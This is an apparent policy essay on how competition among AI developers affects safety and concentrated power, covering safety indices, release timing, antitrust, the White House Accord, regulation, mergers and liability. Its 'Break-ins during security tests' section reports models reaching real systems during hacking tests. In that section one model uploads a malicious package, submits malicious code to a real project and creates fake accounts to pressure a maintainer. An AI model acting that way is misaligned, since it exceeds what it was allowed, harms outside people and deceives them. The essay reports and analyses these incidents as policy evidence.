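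These grades rely heavily on what companies disclose. The five that answered the survey average 1.83 and the four that didn't average 0.58, though answering is itself one of the indicators. Going by the letter grades, leaving out the information-sharing area would change the ranking only by moving Alibaba just above Z.ai. But a company that tests carefully and keeps the results secret would lose points in other areas too. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice and can't verify what companies report.

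One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This measures agreement with the institute's own goals more than care in testing. Another indicator is whether a company stops customers from training away its safeguards, which is very hard for a developer that publishes its weights. Chinese developers also answer to regulators at home and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies, though the institute gave the experts background on Chinese rules. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of country, business model and market position.

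Changes over time are a little more informative, because a company's country and business model usually stay the same. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in December 2025. By the summer, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Meta had published a more detailed framework, and xAI had for the first time failed to answer the survey. The two companies were chasing the same leaders but moved in opposite directions, which suggests that management has a good deal of choice even under pressure. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert, so part of the change may come from the grading.

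The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Yet these are also the four highest-rated companies. Developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral had promised much less, so counting weakened promises would make the more careful companies look worse.

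### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, models from several large developers entered real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. The Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

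Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In a separate test by AISI in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

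Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta rank first, third and fourth in the safety index, which stopped collecting evidence eight weeks before the first of Anthropic's disclosures. So neither size nor a relatively good rating prevented these accidents. But the incidents don't show that large developers are more careless than small ones, because nobody has published how many tests each company ran. Suppose a leader runs 10,000 tests and has four break-ins, while a fringe developer runs 100. Even if the fringe developer were ten times as likely to have a break-in on each test, it would have a 67% chance of having none. It might also fail to notice a break-in, or decide not to report it.

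A hurried team is more likely to connect a test to the internet by mistake, but nobody has shown that competition caused any of these mistakes.

### Before and after a close rival appears

Since developers differ in so many ways, it helps to compare one developer with itself, before and after a strong rival arrives.

Google had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but let few outsiders use it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" after testing it, and that a senior manager had overruled an internal assessment that it wasn't ready. Google presented Bard as an experiment and said that responsible AI remained a priority. These events are strong evidence that ChatGPT changed when Google released its chatbot,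 but weaker evidence that it lowered Google's standard for release, because that claim relies on employees' accounts.

The second case is less clear. After DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI launched its o3-mini model four days later. But Altman had announced before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so it arrived on schedule. Deep Research, the product whose safety report was about three weeks late, followed two days after o3-mini and is more likely to have been released early.

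In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" inside the company, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come out 97 days after GPT-5. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but wasn't the reason for its timing. Despite the shorter interval, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 on the day of its release.

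Developers have sometimes slowed down despite having close rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and didn't release a version with more safeguards to the public until June. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

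That restriction was real but limited. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. The August announcement described tighter controls under which development would continue, but didn't specify whether they met the standard for a Critical model. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical.

Both companies held back when they had found a specific, demonstrable danger. Developers may be less willing to delay an ordinary release over vague worries when a rival is launching. Waiting is also easier for a developer that is ahead, so these cases don't show what either company would have done if a rival had already been selling an equally capable model.

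Comparing one company at two dates still has a weakness, because other things change in the meantime. Suppose a developer cuts its model testing from 12 weeks to 6 after a rival appears. If a similar developer without a new rival went from 12 weeks to 9 over the same period because automated tests had improved, the rival would account for only about three of the six lost weeks. Such a second developer is hard to find in AI, since all the frontier companies see the same launches. Each of these cases also involves one strong rival, so they provide little evidence on whether a sixth frontier developer would make the other five hurry more.

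Companies' internal schedules would be better evidence than release dates. They would show when a developer planned to launch a model, which tests it planned to finish by then, and what it cut or moved after a rival's announcement. Outsiders mostly learn these details from employees who talk to journalists, and employees are more likely to talk when they think a launch was rushed.

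## How rules, agreements and mergers change the trade-off

A cautious developer can't make its rivals cautious. An agreement or a law can hold several developers to the same standard, and a merger can turn two rivals into one company, but each of these also changes who has power. If the three largest developers negotiated a pause, they might prevent a disaster, but they would also get used to making joint decisions that their customers couldn't avoid.

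### How many developers can keep an agreement

Suppose n equal developers agree to hold back, and each earns 1/n of the industry's profit in every period. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole industry's profit for one period. The others then stop holding back too, and nobody earns anything after that. If δ is the weight a developer gives to the next period's profit compared with this one's, keeping the agreement is worth

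(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ))

and breaking it is worth 1. Restraint therefore lasts only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

which is 0.67 for three developers and 0.90 for ten.

A period is the time rivals need to notice a breach and respond, so faster inspection raises δ. Suppose a developer weights profits a year from now at 54% of profits today, because it prefers money sooner and sees a 40% chance that somebody will win the race by then.

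| Time needed to notice a breach | δ | Most developers that can keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.54 | 2 |
| 6 months | 0.73 | 3 |
| 3 months | 0.86 | 7 |
| 1 month | 0.95 | 19 |

The formula assumes the largest possible reward for cheating and the harshest possible punishment. More generally, if a developer earns c per period by keeping the agreement, d by breaking it and p once it has collapsed, the condition is δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p). In the earlier invented release example, c was 10, d was 13 and p was 7, so δ has to be at least 0.5.

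Real developers also aren't equal, and one that is far behind gains little from the agreement, so it loses little if the agreement collapses. The punishment for a breach is a return to racing, which endangers everyone, so the other developers may prefer to forgive it, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

An agreement that lowers deployment risk can also raise market power, because the formula for when developers would keep it is the same one economists use for price cartels. Developers patient enough to keep a pause could also keep prices high, and inspections that reveal how many chips each rival is using would help them do it. An independent inspector could reduce that danger by collecting the figures and telling the developers only whether someone has broken the agreement.

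### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of such a case can deter useful cooperation even when that cooperation is legal. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law permits. That December the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, published in 2000.

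Cooperation becomes legally riskier as it gets closer to limiting what companies sell. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which left both free to release whatever they liked. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to share safety information. This kind of cooperation becomes more valuable as more developers join. If five developers searched independently and each found 30% of a certain type of flaw, together they would find about 83%.

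An agreement to delay releases is different, because the companies agree to sell less for a while. US courts tend to reject the argument that competition itself is unsafe. A society of professional engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Rivals can also agree to do less for safety. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of agreeing to delay pollution controls.

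In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the potential harm to paying subscribers. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one. Those statements may not be enough to win the case, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't sufficient evidence of an agreement, and any company may slow down on its own.

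AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

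Some lawyers think an exemption is unnecessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Companies can ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a plan. They can also register a joint research venture, which limits antitrust damages to the actual loss. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate among invited contributors, includes the position that existing antitrust principles are enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion.

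That seems right for joint testing and accident reports, where clear guidance would probably be enough. A common speed limit is a harder case. If Congress set one, the companies wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves, and they are already allowed to lobby together for such a law. An exemption matters most when the government won't act, but it would then let the largest companies decide the pace for their customers. Congress could limit the damage by making the exemption temporary, restricting it to named dangerous abilities and requiring an official to attend the companies' discussions.

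### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

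The Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. A developer could double its pace and still keep every promise, as long as its controls passed the audits. Gan concludes that the audits could lower risk by making developers work harder on safety, but wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from speeding up.

The signatories also don't include Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, or any Chinese or European developer. These absences matter most for harms that a single careless release could cause.

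The audits' value depends on who chooses the auditors. If developers do, an auditor may want to please them, as New York's garages pleased drivers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the firms that checked their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution.

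The Accord has little direct effect on concentrated power because it doesn't stop anyone from entering the market. That could change if it became law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding regulation based on the Accord. If that regulation passed, six large companies would have helped shape rules for smaller rivals that weren't involved in the Accord.

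### Rules with fixed costs

Fixed costs threaten fringe developers at a much lower level than they threaten the leaders. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic, but 8% for one with $250 million in revenue, which is about what Moonshot earns. In the earlier entry example, the market had room for seven developers that each just covered a fixed cost of $1 billion. Any extra cost would push one of them out, but the remaining six could each absorb another $300 million a year.

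The best-known evidence comes from the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%, equivalent to a fall of about 15% in the effective number of firms.

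The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites could be liable for their vendors' mistakes, so they had a reason to choose well-known ones. Small vendors may therefore have left even if they could afford to comply. A hospital legally responsible for its AI supplier's errors might similarly choose Google over a start-up.

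Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger losses among phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. The law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and new arrivals fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been abusing people's data, in which case their departure was a benefit. Rules can also help small firms, because a start-up that passes the same official test as OpenAI can show the result to a bank that has never heard of it.

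### How three laws treat small developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, exempt smaller companies from many of their duties. The EU's AI Act bases a developer's duties more on how much computing power it used to train its model.

| Law | Who has the main safety duties | What smaller developers get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any developer of a model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for many breaches |
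| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue over $500 million | No duty to publish a safety framework, but they must still report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act | Developers above similar thresholds, after amendments | Exemption from the main duties |

A revenue threshold protects new entrants, but it is a poor measure of danger. Moonshot's best model trailed the leading closed models by only three months in early December, yet the company could stay below the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 regardless of what its model could do. SB 53 does count the revenue of affiliated companies, which stops a rich parent company from avoiding the rules through a small subsidiary.

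A computing threshold tracks danger more closely, but it goes out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

Regulators could combine the two approaches by excusing small developers from duties whose value depends on the number of users, such as detailed consumer reports, but requiring every developer to test for abilities that are dangerous after even a single release. If a government laboratory ran those tests for free, taxpayers would bear the fixed cost and it wouldn't keep start-ups out.

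### Control over releases

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to end the previous government's rules on advanced AI and treated AI development as a race with China (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Its approach changed in 2026, and a June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. In return for access, the framework offers the companies protections for their intellectual property, along with confidentiality and security requirements.

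The government has also used less voluntary methods. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

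Thirty days of government testing could catch a model that helps people build weapons, but it would probably miss harms that appear only after months of use. It also doesn't cover models that a developer uses internally. The delay doesn't change developers' relative positions if all of them wait, but a leader that waits while its rivals don't loses a third of a three-month lead.

Release controls reduce a developer's power to act alone but give that power to officials. An official could delay a company that had criticised the president and approve a friendly one immediately. The government would also see the best hacking models before anyone else. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. That secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. Published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court would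 limit officials' power, but they might also slow officials in stopping a dangerous release.

In June, Amodei proposed regulating AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. Aviation offers some support for both sides, since flying is extremely safe but two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets. Development costs probably explain more of that concentration than safety rules do. A regulator can also come to depend on a company it supervises. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

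### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes the plan's three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries.

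In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects that Anthropic is winning it. He also doubts that the industry should police itself. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate those developers' power just as others were trying to catch up.

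The effect of a slowdown depends on who has to slow down. We would expect followers to catch up if only the leaders slowed down. Suppose a follower is six months of normal progress behind the leaders.

| Kind of slowdown | Gap after one year, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|
| Only the leaders halve their pace | 0 |
| Everyone halves their pace | 6 |
| Followers stop for a year to get a licence, and the leaders continue | 18 |

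Limiting only the most capable models would help followers, while requiring a licence that existing leaders already held would entrench those leaders. Halving every developer's pace would preserve the ranking, but a follower six months behind would need a year to reach the leaders' present level.

A speed limit could make room for more developers. In the example based on Sutton's model, four developers in a $640 billion market each earned $40 billion and spent it all trying to improve quality. If a common rule capped that spending at $10 billion each, the market could support eight developers. But the new developers would need time to reach the cap, and the leaders could use that time to sign long contracts and build their agents into customers' systems.

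The effect of a limit also depends on what it covers. A limit only on public releases could concentrate power the most, because the leaders could keep improving models for their own use while everyone else had only older ones. A limit on development would reduce both that advantage and the risk from internal models, but it is much harder to enforce.

The Trump administration objected, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If leading American developers halved their pace, a Chinese developer that was three months behind and kept its own pace would catch up in six months. It might take longer if its progress depends on copying American models.

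Amodei's second essay, on November 30, was more specific. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If a new model normally arrives every two months and all work on its successor stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 23%, and 60 to 90 days would at least double it. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

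### Mergers

Under their merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. At their 2026 spending shares of 55% and 31%, a merger between Anthropic and OpenAI would add 3,410 points. Anthropic would exceed the threshold even by buying a company with 1% of the market, which would add 110 points.

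Blocking a merger between the leading developers protects customers and keeps a check on both companies, but it also lets the race continue. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities of 2, 1.8 and 1, merging the two leaders would reduce the risk from 60% to zero because no rival could threaten the merged company. For the same reason, this merger would concentrate power more than any other.

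Stopping a leader from buying a fringe developer is easier to justify, because such a deal does little to slow the race but removes a company that might later have become a serious rival. Deals like Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff can escape merger rules because the start-up continues to exist. But the UK's competition authority treated that hiring as a merger in 2024, and cleared it.

A bust would make merger control harder. If the smaller company is about to fail and has no other suitable buyer, US law may allow a merger that would otherwise be illegal. Blocking the merger could leave that company racing to survive, while allowing it could give the market leader the company's engineers and customers.

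### Access to computing power

A rule that made cloud companies serve all developers on equal terms would stop them from shutting out developers whose models compete with their own, but it wouldn't increase the supply of chips. The rule would have little effect on deployment risk unless it brought another developer to the frontier.

SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public cluster that would add computing resources for researchers and others who can't afford large systems. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more computing lowers risk only when there are few firms, so giving it to many new developers could be dangerous. But a cluster of 10,000 chips is unlikely to create a frontier developer, because the leaders have hundreds of thousands. Governments could avoid most of the danger by reserving the cluster for safety research and for academics who check the leaders' claims.

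Cloud companies could also refuse to serve developers that skip basic safety tests. That would make a safety rule hard to ignore, since a developer can't train a large model without chips. But it would also let a few suppliers regulate their own competitors, so a public agency would need to decide who had failed the tests.

### A public developer or a single national project

A publicly owned developer could put safety before profit and sell models at cost. It would also provide the government with experts whose salaries didn't depend on a company. In the fixed-pool race model, a public project that prioritised safety could make private developers more careful as well.

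However, a public developer has to be close to the frontier to influence private ones. In 2025 Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights and documented training data. It is useful for research and public services, but it was well behind the leading models, so it put little pressure on their developers. A public developer that reached the frontier could give a president more power than any private company has, unless an independent board ran it and legislators could inspect its work.

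A single national project would go further by ending the domestic race, which is the main argument for it. But the race with other countries would continue, and as Forethought argues, the project would remove most of the outsiders able to challenge the people in charge.

### Liability and insurance

Compulsory insurance can give a judgment-proof developer a financial reason to prevent harms it could never pay for. The earlier developer with $50 million in assets had no such reason to spend $5 million on halving a 2% chance of a $1 billion harm. If it had to insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer could see whether it took the precaution, the precaution would lower a fair premium from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer would take it. With only $300 million of compulsory cover, the precaution would save $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer wouldn't take it.

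The required cover therefore has to grow with the harm a model could do. This also makes insurance easier on small developers than a flat compliance cost. At the same odds, a start-up whose model could do at most $1 million of harm would pay a premium of about $20,000. A start-up that couldn't afford the premium for a model capable of $1 billion of harm would have to leave the market, but because of the danger it posed rather than its size. Still, the Texas bonds drove out many small oil companies, so some increase in concentration is likely.

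The US nuclear industry has a partial solution to insurers' reluctance to cover very large harms. Reactor owners buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. This gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the law caps their liability, so they have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. An insurance pool run by the leading AI developers could keep newcomers out of the market by refusing them membership.

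In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests another way to deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Weil argues that courts should impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm and had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. The developer would pay $10 million for the actual harm, plus $100 million for the expected harm from a disaster whose damages no court could collect. Courts would have to estimate such odds after the fact, which would be very hard. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages much above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

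Liability gives officials less new power than licensing does, because it doesn't require developers to get permission to release a model. But scaled insurance would be especially expensive for developers of powerful open-weight models, who can't withdraw them after an accident. Fewer of those models would mean less misuse, but also fewer alternatives for customers who want to avoid a dominant supplier.

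### Instruments that reduce one danger without raising the other

Nobody has measured most of these effects for AI developers, so the table gives the likely direction of each.

| Instrument | Deployment risk | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing and accident reports, open to all developers | Lower | Little change |
| Private agreement to slow down | Lower while it lasts | Higher |
| Legal speed limit on the most capable models only | Lower | Lower for leading developers, higher for officials |
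| Safety rules with high fixed costs | Lower | Higher |
| Release permits at officials' discretion | Lower for dangers that tests can find | Higher, mainly in government |
| Blocking mergers between leaders | Higher or unchanged | Lower |
| Stopping leaders from buying fringe developers | Little change | Lower |
| Public computing for new developers | Higher if they reach the frontier | Lower |
| Single national project | Disputed | Higher |
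| Insurance scaled to possible harm | Lower | Slightly higher |

A few measures could reduce both concentrated power and deployment risk. Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing, which SB 53 includes, would help them expose a rushed safety test or a secret plan to make a model loyal to the company's chief executive. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could look for both problems. These measures depend on people being willing to speak and on somebody having the authority to act on what they say.

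The other instruments may work better in combination than alone. Merger control can keep developers separate while a common safety rule stops them from competing by cutting tests. Public money can pay for small developers' tests so that the rule doesn't drive them out. This still leaves power with whoever enforces the rule, so safety regulation needs clear criteria and independent courts as much as it needs the tests.
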